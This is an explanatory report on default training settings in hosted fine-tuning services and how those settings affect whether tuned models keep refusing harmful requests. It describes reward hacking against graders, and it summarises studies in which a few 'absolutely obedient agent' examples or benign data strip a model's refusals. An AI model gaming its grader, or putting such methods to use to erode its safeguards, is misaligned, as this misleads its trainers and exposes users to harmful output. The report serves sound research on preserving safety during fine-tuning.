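# Default training settings in hosted fine-tuning services and their effect on model alignment

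## How hosted fine-tuning works and what a default setting is

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works, usually on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose, such as writing in a company's house style or filling in a particular kind of form. In a hosted service, the vendor trains the model on its own computers. The customer supplies the examples, or a rule for scoring the model's answers, and then uses the tuned model over the internet.

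A training run also needs a few numbers, called hyperparameters, that the data don't determine, such as how much to change the model at each correction and how many times to go through the examples. Customers can usually set some of these or leave them blank, in which case the vendor's choice, the default, applies. Whether a default can count as a decision about the model's alignment (roughly, its safety, honesty and faithfulness to what its trainers wanted) depends on what the setting does and how the customer left it blank.

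### One job from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a small, complete fine-tuning job. The training file holds ten examples, the fewest OpenAI accepts. Each one pairs a question about the weather in an American city with the desired response, a correctly formatted call to a weather-lookup program. The customer uploads the file, then sends a request containing only the file's identifier and the name of a small base model, GPT-4.1 nano. The request doesn't specify a learning rate, a batch size or the number of passes through the data. It doesn't specify a training method either, because OpenAI assumes supervised fine-tuning unless the customer asks for another method.

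The job finishes about fifteen minutes later, and OpenAI returns a record of it. The fields that the customer left out now contain the resolved values, which are the settings used during the run: ten passes through the data, one example at a time, and a learning-rate multiplier of 1. The record also contains the tuned model's name, which the customer then uses in requests in place of the base model's name. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model from the last three passes, in case an earlier version performs better than the final one.

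A customer who specified no settings got a model that had been trained on each example ten times. Ten passes may be sensible for such a small file, but OpenAI's guide gives the number without the rule behind it, so a customer with ten thousand examples could not work out from this record how many passes to expect.

OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start jobs from January 6, 2027. They can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. Together AI offers a similar service, and its *Create job* reference page also lists a training file and a model name as the only required fields.

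### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method in the weather job, trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each example, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the desired answer, then adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. The procedure does not distinguish the features of an answer that the customer wants from incidental ones, so training on correct but rude answers also teaches the model to be rude.

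Google Cloud offered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a packaged product, and *RLHF Tuning with Vertex AI* (Huizenga and Wang, 2024) describes its two phases. First, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with the rankings. Then the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. At one customer, the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, human-resources experts judged machine-written résumés. They found 70% of the untuned model's résumés good enough to use, compared with 76% after supervised tuning and 87% after RLHF. The article doesn't give the number of résumés. The RLHF run also had preference data that the supervised run lacked, so its higher score can't be credited to the method alone.

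Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) keeps the loop of answering and scoring but lets the customer write the scoring rule, which OpenAI calls a grader. The grader can be a short program or another model. The example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a reasoning model, o4-mini, to fill in security questionnaires for a fictional company. Half of each score depends on whether the model's "yes", "no" or "needs review" matches the answer key, and the other half is GPT-4o's mark, between 0 and 1, for the accompanying explanation. OpenAI's servers generate several answers to each question with the model, score them and shift the model towards the better ones. The technical reference, *Create fine-tuning job*, lists seven hyperparameters for this method. OpenAI's example sets one, the level of reasoning effort, and leaves the other six blank.

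Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, without a reward model. For each answer, the training program calculates how much more probable the tuned model makes it than the original model did, then widens the gap between the two results in favor of the better answer. This comparison with the original model matters for one of the settings below.

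### What the settings control

The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the model. Thinking Machines Lab, which rents out a training service called Tinker, says in its *LoRA Primer* that the learning rate is usually the most important hyperparameter. OpenAI lets customers set only a multiplier on its own base rate, so the "1" in the weather job means that OpenAI used its base rate, but the customer can't tell from it what that rate was.

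A batch is the group of examples that the training program processes before making one correction to the model. Each correction is called a step, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. The weather job had ten examples, a batch size of one and ten epochs, so it took a hundred steps. With a batch size of ten, it would have taken ten steps, each based on the average over all ten examples.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the model's original weights, the billions of numbers that training normally adjusts, unchanged and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. A single large weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying two thin matrices of rank 32 produces a change to the whole matrix, while training only about 1.6% as many numbers. Much of the hosted market uses LoRA. Tinker offers it instead of full fine-tuning, Together AI uses it unless the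 customer asks for full training, and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes it as the company's method.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, kept so that the training program can measure how far the tuned model has drifted from it. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The program takes text produced by the tuned model, computes the log probability that each model assigns to it, and averages the difference. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. A KL penalty multiplies this number by a coefficient called beta and subtracts it from the reward. DPO also has a beta, which is built into its comparison of preference pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the penalty is there to prevent over-optimization, in which training that pushes too far toward a reward can make a model repeat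 itself, switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches wildly wrong answers.

### Four forms of preset

A published default is a stated value that applies if the customer sets nothing. Together AI, for example, publishes a default of one epoch, so a customer can know before paying that the model will see each example once. An automatic setting is a field left at "auto", which the vendor fills using a rule it may not disclose. The ten epochs in the weather job were set this way. The customer learns the chosen value from the job record, if at all.

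Some settings have no default, and the run can't start until the customer enters a value. Tinker's reinforcement-learning recipes handle the learning rate this way. This suits Tinker because its customers write the training loop themselves and rent the infrastructure to run it. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* contrasts Tinker with services that take an upload and handle the training.

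Last, the vendor may fix a value that the customer can't change in that product, which makes it a hidden setting. Hidden settings are hard to document. In *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer could find only the number of epochs in the technical reference. Another user, who was not speaking for OpenAI, replied that the remaining parameters were "now handled internally". *Hyperparameters reference*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lists every setting that customers can change when they train a model over several turns of conversation, and it has no row for a KL penalty. Customers can't tell from the table whether the service applies no penalty or applies one at a fixed strength.

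Which form a setting takes depends on the product. Learning rate, for example, appears in all four forms. It is published at Together AI, automatic at OpenAI and required at Tinker, and it was once hidden at OpenAI if the forum reply is right. The forms also overlap somewhat. Together AI uses LoRA when the customer doesn't specify a method, but a customer who explicitly requests LoRA must also supply the adapter's rank and a scaling factor, neither of which has a stated default. Required fields often come with a recommended value in an accompanying tutorial, which people copy. If most customers used that value unchanged, it would work much like a default, even though the customer would formally have chosen it.

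### When a setting counts as an alignment decision

Vendors use "align" broadly. OpenAI presents RFT as a way to align a model with objectives "like style, safety, or domain accuracy", and by that definition any successful fine-tuning job is an alignment job. In this report, alignment refers more narrowly to whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, and pursues the goal its trainers intended.

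A model can keep one aligned behavior after fine-tuning and lose another. After a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the model for harmful content in 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. The categories don't cover plain falsehood or reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the grader without doing the task. OpenAI advises customers to inspect the model for reward hacking themselves.

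Reward hacking is easy to set up by accident. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 304*, the model practises sums, and the sample program counts an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the reply. A model could get full marks by listing many numbers, as long as the right one was among them. This is only a teaching example, and the prompt does call for a single number. Even so, training reinforces any reply that contains the right number, which is slightly different from the trainer's goal of teaching arithmetic.

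A training setting counts as an alignment decision only if changing it within its ordinary range measurably changes one of these behaviours. The range a service accepts can be much wider than the ordinary one. Together AI accepts any learning rate from 0.00000001 to 0.01, a millionfold span. A rate near the bottom would probably leave the model almost unchanged and one near the top would probably wreck it, so results at either extreme are a poor guide to the default. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* gives a hundredfold range for reinforcement learning, which is closer to what a customer might try. Even within that range, a gentle setting can preserve refusals simply because the model learned less of everything, including the customer's task. Experiments therefore need to report how well the model learned its task, as well as how safe it remained, to distinguish protection from undertraining.

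The vendor must also have been able to foresee the effect. Its own documentation sometimes shows that it knew the risk. Tinker's recipes apply no KL penalty by default, but in Tutorial 402 Thinking Machines Lab warns that reinforcement learning without one can lead to reward hacking and the loss of general abilities, and suggests a moderate penalty as a starting point. Whether an effect was foreseeable depends on when the vendor made the decision. If researchers discover an effect two years after a vendor set a default, the original choice fails this test, but a decision to keep the default after reading their paper may pass it.

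Somebody must also have chosen the value. A default may be there because an engineer compared alternatives, because it came with borrowed software, or because the code needed a starting value. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* offers a fairly clear example of choosing, since the company uses benchmarks to adjust the default number of epochs to the size of the customer's data "to optimize model output quality". On a lenient reading, this counts if the effect on safety was measurable and foreseeable, because people are responsible for the known side effects of their choices. A stricter reading would require evidence that someone considered refusals or honesty when picking the number, and very few defaults come with a published reason of that kind. The two readings lead to different conclusions, so it helps to state which one is being used.

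One objection to this is that data and reward shape a model's behaviour far more than settings do. OpenAI's description of the grader supports this objection, since it says the grader "encodes whatever you care about" and the tuned model reflects those priorities. A customer who uploads a thousand answers explaining how to pick locks will probably get a model that explains how to pick locks, at any workable learning rate. A stronger KL penalty might slow the arithmetic model's shift towards listing numbers, but it would not fix the marking rule. On this view, the customer determines what the model learns, and the vendor's presets affect how fast and how thoroughly it learns.

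That is a claim about relative size, so experiments can provide evidence on it. They would need to vary one setting while holding the data fixed, then vary the data while holding the setting fixed, and compare the effects on refusals, honesty and reward hacking. Even if the objection is right about any single job, the vendor could still bear some responsibility, because each customer brings different data while the same preset, or the same rule for computing one, applies to everyone who leaves the field blank.

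## How vendors set, describe and disclose their defaults

Vendors differ widely in how much they disclose about their defaults. Some publish the default value and a reason for it, while others publish a value that means little without a second number they don't disclose.

### The services still open in late 2026

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new users on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 closed it to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027.

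OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions, including any model a reader made by following the weather example. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini follow on January 14, 2027. A customer who tunes one of these four on January 5, the last day tuning is possible, will have about nine days to use the result.

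Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Foundry service, which offers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, along with a few open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning also lists o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. In April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's first closure notice, Microsoft added a training tier for o4-mini and three more models that could act as graders (Microsoft, 2026).

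Google offers fine-tuning for its own Gemini models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Amazon also sells more configurable training through SageMaker. Together AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Oracle and NVIDIA offer fine-tuning too, NVIDIA through its NeMo software suite.

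### What customers can set and what they can see

OpenAI's *Methods* lists three settings for SFT: a learning-rate multiplier, the batch size and the number of epochs. DPO adds beta, and RFT has seven settings. Customers can enter a number for each setting or leave it at "auto", except for reasoning effort, which has named levels. None of the RFT settings controls a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether OpenAI applies one, as is also the case for Amazon's multi-turn training.

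Microsoft's Foundry uses the same request format as OpenAI, including the field names, so OpenAI's way of presenting settings will remain in use after OpenAI's own platform closes. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* gives "auto" as the default for every SFT and DPO setting. Microsoft discloses one rule, which is for batch size. If a customer enters -1, the service uses 0.2% of the number of training examples, up to a maximum of 256, so a file of 10,000 examples produces a batch of 20. For epochs, Microsoft says only that the number depends on the data. For RFT, it says the service fills in automatic settings using "heuristics", which it doesn't describe.

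Google lets Gemini customers set the number of epochs, the size of the LoRA adapter and a learning-rate multiplier. Google Cloud's *Class SupervisedHyperParameters (2.9.0)* also has fields for the batch size and the learning rate itself, but these work only with open-source models. Gemini's batch size is therefore hidden, but a customer could probably estimate it, because Google records the epoch and step of each saved checkpoint. For example, if 500 examples took ten steps per epoch, the batch size was about 50, assuming that Google doesn't merge short examples.

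Amazon's practice varies by product. AWS's *Selecting hyperparameters*, part of its guide to the Nova models, lists three settings with a default for each. *RFTHyperParameters*, which covers Bedrock, makes the batch size optional and states a permitted range but no default. *RFT*, which covers SageMaker's serverless product, lists twenty fields, nineteen of them required, including an on-off switch for a KL penalty and a field for its strength. AWS presets everything else using "optimized defaults". For two other SageMaker products, AWS publishes the full list of settings in its recipes. It evidently hides them in the serverless product to keep that product simple, since it shows them to customers of the other two.

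Together AI is among the most open vendors. It publishes most defaults in its technical reference and returns the learning rate, epochs and batch size in the job record. However, it packs several short examples into one sequence to save computing time, so the effective batch size may differ from the number in the record, even if the customer chose that number. Oracle's *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI* also lists defaults, some of which depend on the base model, and describes a page for each tuned model that shows its settings.

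NVIDIA's *Hyperparameter Options* has the longest list of all, but NVIDIA does not recommend every default in it. One of the methods it covers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. The default is one answer per prompt, which leaves no group to compare it with, and NVIDIA describes 4 to 16 as typical. A second setting, on by default, compares each answer with the average of the others, and NVIDIA suggests turning it off when there are three answers or fewer. A customer who left both settings unchanged would therefore get a combination that NVIDIA advises against. The default of one answer looks like a placeholder that the software needed rather than a deliberate choice.

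Tinker's customers can see most settings by reading their own training code. Thinking Machines Lab's *SL Hyperparameters* also describes a program that the company supplies for comparing settings. The program saves a configuration file for every run.

The table compares these products. "Known in advance" means the vendor states the value, so a customer can learn it without a record of the run.

| Product and method | Settings the customer can reach | Form | Can the customer see the resolved value? |
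|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SFT | Learning-rate multiplier, batch size, epochs | Automatic; base learning rate hidden | Yes, except the base rate |
| OpenAI, DPO | The same, plus beta | Automatic; base rate hidden | Unclear |
| OpenAI, RFT | As for SFT, plus evaluation, compute and reasoning effort | Automatic; base rate and any KL penalty hidden | Unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry, SFT and DPO | As at OpenAI | Automatic, with a published rule for batch size; base rate hidden | Unclear |
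| Microsoft Foundry, RFT | As at OpenAI | Automatic; published default for reasoning effort | Unclear |
| Google Cloud, SFT of Gemini | Learning-rate multiplier, epochs, adapter size | Multiplier published; epochs and adapter size automatic; batch size and base rate hidden | Epochs, through the checkpoints |
| Google Cloud, SFT of open models | The same, plus batch size and the learning rate itself | Optional, default not stated | Unclear |
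| AWS Nova, SFT | Learning rate, warm-up, epochs | Published | Known in advance |
| AWS Bedrock, RFT | Learning rate, batch size, epochs | Optional; batch size has no stated default | Unclear |
| AWS SageMaker serverless, RFT | Learning rate, batch size, epochs, KL penalty and many others | Mostly required; the rest hidden | Only what the customer entered |
| Together AI, SFT and DPO | Learning rate, batch size, epochs and others | Mostly published; batch size automatic | Yes, in the job record |
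| Thinking Machines Tinker, SFT | Learning rate, adapter rank, schedule | Set in the customer's code | Yes, in a saved file |
| Thinking Machines Tinker, RFT | Learning rate, KL penalty, group size and others | Learning rate required; the rest published | Known in advance |
| Oracle, SFT | Learning rate, batch size, epochs, early stopping, LoRA settings | Published | Yes, on the model's page |
| NVIDIA NeMo, SFT, DPO and GRPO | Nearly everything, including the KL penalty for DPO and GRPO | Published | Known in advance |

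### Multipliers of an unpublished number

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all offer a learning-rate multiplier, but they define it differently. OpenAI describes it as a scaling factor for the learning rate. Microsoft applies it to the learning rate used in pre-training, the model's original training on a large body of text. Google applies it to its own recommended learning rate. None of these definitions includes the value of the rate being multiplied. Google's web console instructions add to the confusion by describing the multiplier as the "step size at each iteration", which is the definition of the learning rate itself.

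There is a reasonable case for multipliers, because the best learning rate differs between models and customers may not know it. With a multiplier, they can leave the field at 1 on any model and raise or lower it if the first result disappoints. However, multipliers cause problems when someone needs to compare two runs.

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained a small Llama model and two OpenAI models to answer questions in a conversational tone, and tried to use the same settings for all three. They could match the batch size and the number of epochs, but they could control OpenAI's learning rate only through a multiplier. They set it to 1.0 and found no explanation of it in the official documentation. Their results table lists the OpenAI models' learning rate as "unknown".

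The learning rate had a large effect in the Llama runs. In one configuration with 100 training examples, 32% of answers were conversational enough at the lowest rate and 95% at the highest. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell where in that range the learning rates for its two models fell. The experiment measured readability, not safety, but a researcher testing refusals on OpenAI's service would face the same problem.

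A customer can see the resolved value and still not know what scale it is on, as happened in *Finetuning*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The customer had 1,700 training examples and had got good results from a multiplier of 0.16 on a model that OpenAI was about to retire. On the replacement model, 0.16 was far too weak to teach even the format of the answers. The automatic setting resolved to 2.0, more than twelve times as high, and the customer found that the model then copied its examples too closely.

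Microsoft recommends trying multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2. That range would have suited the forum customer's old model but not the new one, so it may be left over from the older service. In OpenAI's weather job, the automatic setting resolved to 1, five times the top of Microsoft's range. Either the two companies recommend very different training for closely related models, or their multipliers apply to different base rates, in which case a customer who moves from OpenAI to Foundry can't reuse the same multiplier.

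The form of a setting can also change over time. OpenAI's older service let customers set the multiplier, but the reply in *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters* suggests that OpenAI later removed that option. The other settings had returned by the later discussion in *Finetuning*, where one participant believed that OpenAI's fixed learning rate had been quite high in the meantime, though customers had no way to check.

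When a vendor sets the learning rate as a multiplier of its own recommended rate, it can change the actual rate without customers seeing the change. If Google halved its recommended rate, the default multiplier would still be 1, and job records from before and after the change would look identical. There is no evidence that Google or any other vendor has done this. But a customer who retrains a model on the same data every month, and one month gets a model that refuses less, could not rule out such a change as the cause.

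Thinking Machines Lab publishes the full formula for its recommended learning rate in *SL hyperparams*. The formula starts with a base rate of 0.00005 and multiplies it by ten for LoRA. It then divides 2,000 by the model's hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model), raises the result to a power that depends on the model family, and multiplies the rate by that number. For a Llama model with a hidden size of 4,000, the power is 0.781 and the recommended rate is about 0.0003. The company calls the formula its current best estimate. It may work poorly for some jobs, but anyone can test it, and customers can see if the company changes a constant.

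### The advice to leave settings alone

Most vendors tell customers to begin with the defaults. In *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, Google Cloud recommends submitting a first job without changing them. Microsoft recommends automatic values for initial training, and AWS and Oracle recommend starting with their published values. In a post introducing direct preference optimization, Microsoft tells customers to choose settings as needed but adds that "our defaults work well too". In a walkthrough of reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, AWS treats changes to the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as optional.

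Google Cloud also publishes a sample program, *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases*. Its lines for setting the number of epochs, the adapter size and the learning-rate multiplier are all disabled, and a comment above them recommends leaving them unset. Anyone who runs the example as published gets Google's automatic choices for all three.

This is good advice for beginners, who don't know a better value to use and must pay for each failed run. Most of the advice also applies only to the first attempt. Oracle tells customers to check the first model's accuracy and loss, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the desired answers, and to try more data or different settings if they aren't satisfied.

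Under that stopping rule, a customer whose first model scores well has no reason to change the settings, so the vendor's defaults become final in the jobs where the model learned its task. Some of those models may also have become less willing to refuse harmful requests. The customer would not see this in accuracy or loss on their own examples unless those examples included harmful requests.

Thinking Machines Lab gives the opposite advice, telling Tinker's customers to run a sweep, which means training the same model several times with different settings and keeping the best result. The smallest sweep it suggests tries three learning rates with each of two adapter ranks, for a total of six runs. It says even this gives much better results than guessing. Tinker's customers are probably more willing than most to pay for six runs.

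Here too, the sample program picks the run with the lowest loss on the training data, although Thinking Machines Lab recommends measuring loss on separate test data where a customer has some. A customer could follow this advice, reject the default for good reasons, and still choose a setting that weakens refusals, because the comparison doesn't measure refusals.

### What the defaults are optimized for

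AWS doesn't say what SageMaker's "optimized defaults" are optimized for. Google doesn't name the output-quality benchmarks behind its Gemini defaults, so "output quality" could include safe answers or could equally mean accuracy on summaries and translations.

*Finetuning* includes a reply, written from OpenAI's point of view, which states that the company's researchers validated the defaults across many uses and advises customers with unusual needs to try other values and watch the loss. This is some evidence that OpenAI tested the defaults, but it doesn't show whether any of the tests involved harmful requests.

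The descriptions of individual settings are more informative because they explain why a customer might want a higher or lower value. OpenAI and Microsoft both suggest a smaller learning rate to avoid overfitting. Together AI warns that a high rate may cause instability and that extra epochs increase cost. AWS says that larger batches may make RFT on Bedrock more stable and that more epochs take longer. To limit spending, Microsoft pauses any RFT job when its total cost reaches a preset $5,000. None of these descriptions of learning rate, batch size or epochs mentions refusals, honesty or harmful output.

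The settings that hold a model near its starting point are the exception. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* makes the clearest link between such a setting, the KL penalty, and alignment in the narrow sense, in its warning about reward hacking. AWS says that SageMaker's KL penalty "prevents policy drift", where "policy" means the model being trained. NVIDIA says that a stronger penalty makes learning more conservative.

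OpenAI describes beta, the corresponding setting in DPO, as controlling how strictly the new model keeps to its previous behaviour "versus aligning with the provided preferences". The previous behaviour includes the refusals OpenAI trained into the model, as well as its tone and formatting habits, so beta is relevant to safety, but the description doesn't mention this. OpenAI uses "aligning" here to mean matching the customer's preferences. A lower beta matches the model more closely to the customer's examples, so it could weaken the original safety training more. The default is "auto", which OpenAI explains only as a value that the platform configures.

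Vendors do discuss safety elsewhere in the same documentation, as something to test after training. OpenAI runs its 13-category check for harmful content on DPO models too. When a model fails, OpenAI advises the customer to see which categories it failed and look for more training data to address them. It doesn't suggest a higher beta or a lower learning rate. On reward hacking in RFT, Microsoft tells customers that the grader may need more work if training and validation scores diverge. AWS mentions safety as a quality that customers can ask a judge model to score. In each case the vendor points to the data or the reward, which fits the view that these shape behaviour more than settings do.

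Under the stricter definition of choosing, which requires evidence that somebody considered safety, nothing in this documentation shows that the default learning rate, batch size or number of epochs was an alignment decision. The case is stronger for the KL penalty and beta, at least where the vendor explains what they protect. But documentation is weak evidence of what happens inside a company. An engineer may have rejected a higher learning rate because it damaged refusals and never said so publicly.

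OpenAI could have settled part of the question with data it already had. It had the safety results and settings for each completed job, so it could compare failure rates between jobs with automatic settings and jobs where customers chose their own. Customers who change settings may also bring unusual data, which could bias the comparison. Retraining a sample of the same files at two or three learning rates would avoid this problem.

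## Learning rate, batch size and training length

Vendors explain these three settings mostly in terms of stability, overfitting and cost. Researchers have also measured how the settings affect refusals and found that the learning rate matters a good deal. Interpreting those results or comparing vendors' defaults takes a little arithmetic.

### How the settings combine in a run

At each step, the training program computes a gradient for every example in the batch. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in that weight. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights in the opposite direction:

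*new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient*

Most of the experiments below use a version of this rule called Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step whether its gradient is large or small. At a rate of 0.00002, a hundred steps in the same direction could move a weight by about 0.002. The steps usually vary in direction, so the weight ends up closer to where it started.

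Oracle publishes the formula for the number of steps, which ignores some rounding:

*steps = epochs × examples ÷ batch size*

An experiment that changes the batch size but keeps the number of epochs fixed changes both the noise in each weight update and the number of updates.

LoRA brings in another multiplier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the weights of a LoRA-tuned model as

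*W′ = W + (alpha ÷ rank) × BA*

where W is an original weight matrix, B and A are the two thin matrices that training adjusts, and alpha is a scaling factor. Any change to B or A reaches the model multiplied by alpha ÷ rank. The same factor enlarges or shrinks the gradients of B and A, but Adam divides that out, so the factor counts only once.

AWS gives this rule for multi-turn reinforcement learning on SageMaker, where the default learning rate is 0.00004, alpha is 64 and the rank is 32:

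*0.00004 × 64 ÷ 32 = 0.00008*

The effective rate is twice the number in the learning-rate field, and it can change when a customer adjusts the adapter, even if the learning rate stays the same. For example, halving the rank to 16 to get a smaller adapter doubles the effective rate to 0.00016. AWS advises customers who want a larger adapter to double alpha and rank together, which keeps the effective rate the same.

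### The published defaults side by side

| Product and method | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Alpha ÷ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, SFT and DPO | 0.00001 | 1 | "Max" | No stated default |
| Oracle, SFT | Depends on the base model | 3 | Depends on the base model; 8 for one | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| AWS Nova, SFT | 0.00001 | 2 | Hidden | Hidden |
| AWS SageMaker, multi-turn RFT | 0.00004 | 1, with a limit of 50 steps | 128 prompts | 64 ÷ 32 = 2 |

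With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 8, three epochs at Oracle come to 375 steps, unless early stopping ends the run sooner. On SageMaker, one epoch with 1,000 prompts comes to about eight steps, and a customer would need 6,400 prompts to reach the 50-step limit. The methods also differ. In SageMaker's product, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, so a full step uses 1,024 answers, and a prompt whose answers all get the same score contributes nothing to training. AWS recommends 50 steps for screening and 100 for production, so by default even a customer with plenty of prompts gets a screening-length run.

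Microsoft's automatic rule sets the batch size to 0.2% of the number of examples in the training file, so an epoch takes about 500 steps whether the file holds 5,000 examples or 100,000. Adding data therefore makes the batches larger but hardly increases the number of weight updates per epoch.

The learning rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the best rate differs between models and is usually higher for LoRA than for full training. Thinking Machines Lab's formula for LoRA gives a mid-sized Llama model a learning rate about thirty times Together AI's default. The effective difference may be smaller, because Together AI states no default for alpha or rank, and a high ratio of alpha to rank would close part of the gap.

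By default, Nova's learning rate climbs from a low value over the first ten steps, a phase called warm-up. AWS warns that if the warm-up is too long, the rate may never reach the chosen value. It recommends a shorter warm-up for small files: for 1,000 examples, about two steps with Nova Micro and six with Nova Lite. A customer with a small file who keeps the default settings could therefore train at less than the published rate of 0.00001.

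AWS also comes close to publishing a rule that an "auto" setting for epochs could use. For Nova, it recommends one epoch for files of more than 5,000 examples and two for files up to that size. Below 1,000 examples, it suggests duplicating the data to get around the service's limit of five epochs. This advice roughly evens out the amount of training across small and medium files. Counting repeats, a file of 900 examples, duplicated once and trained for five epochs, gives the model 9,000 examples, and a file of 5,000 trained for two epochs gives it 10,000.

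OpenAI's weather job made ten passes through ten examples, which fits the same pattern. This is consistent with a rule that sets the number of passes to reach at least a hundred training examples, counting repeats, but one job isn't enough to establish that.

### The 2023 experiments

Most later work on this question starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers, after removing the examples related to safety. Then they gave the model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model had fully carried out the harmful request.

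Before training, 0.3% of the answers got a 5. After one epoch, the share depended on the settings:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 (about 3,100 steps) | Batch of 32 (about 1,600) | Batch of 64 (about 800) | Batch of 128 (about 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Meta's recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, were the gentlest combination, but fine-tuning with them still raised the share of highly harmful answers from almost zero to about one in six. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 roughly doubled the share at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the share by a little under half, and part of that may come from the eightfold increase in training steps.

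In the table, a few large updates seem to do more damage than many small ones. The run with a batch size of 128 and the higher learning rate produced the more harmful model, at 34.2% against 23.6% for the run with a batch size of 16 and the lower rate. Yet its learning rate multiplied by its number of steps, a rough measure of how far the weights move in total, was only about 0.02, compared with about 0.06 for the other run. Total distance alone therefore doesn't predict the harm.

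Qi and colleagues also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca through OpenAI's service. The model's share of highly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one epoch, then fell to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Llama-2 showed a similar pattern, with 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% after the same numbers of epochs. The researchers suggest that overfitting made the models worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. On this evidence, a customer concerned about safety had no reason to prefer one epoch to five.

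With as few as ten examples, however, an automatic choice of epochs can decide whether an attack works. The same team wrote ten examples, none containing harmful content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". Three epochs on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of highly harmful answers from zero to 7.3%, five epochs to 49.1%, and ten epochs to 87.3%. OpenAI's automatic setting also chose ten epochs for the ten weather examples, but those data are benign and the model is newer, so there is no reason to think that job did similar damage.

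At the time, OpenAI let customers control only the number of epochs, so someone whose model lost its refusals after training on Alpaca could not have tried a lower learning rate. Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publishing them, so by late 2023 OpenAI knew that harmless data could weaken refusals on its own service. The Llama-2 runs also suggested that the learning rate was a cause. This is evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the effects of any default it set or kept after that date.

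The training data mattered more than the settings. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses to 88.8%, far higher than any of the settings tested with Alpaca did.

### Newer models

The basic finding has held up on other models and other harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports more harmful answers from Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels and code.

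In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently fine-tuning reduces safety. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by people, using LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed. In every combination, the models complied with more harmful requests after training. More epochs either raised compliance further or left it unchanged, whereas it fell slightly in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that carried out the request in full, so a model that wrote badly could look safer, while Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues counted any answer that gave substantial help.

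Two Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs, with settings identical except for the random seed, complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. Several of the batch-size differences in the 2023 table are smaller than this 9-point gap and could be noise. The learning-rate differences, at 16 to 23 percentage points, are less likely to be.

Fraser and colleagues also held the settings fixed and changed the data. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less damage. The same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs can therefore be nearly harmless or quite harmful, depending on how much the answers differ from what the model would have written.

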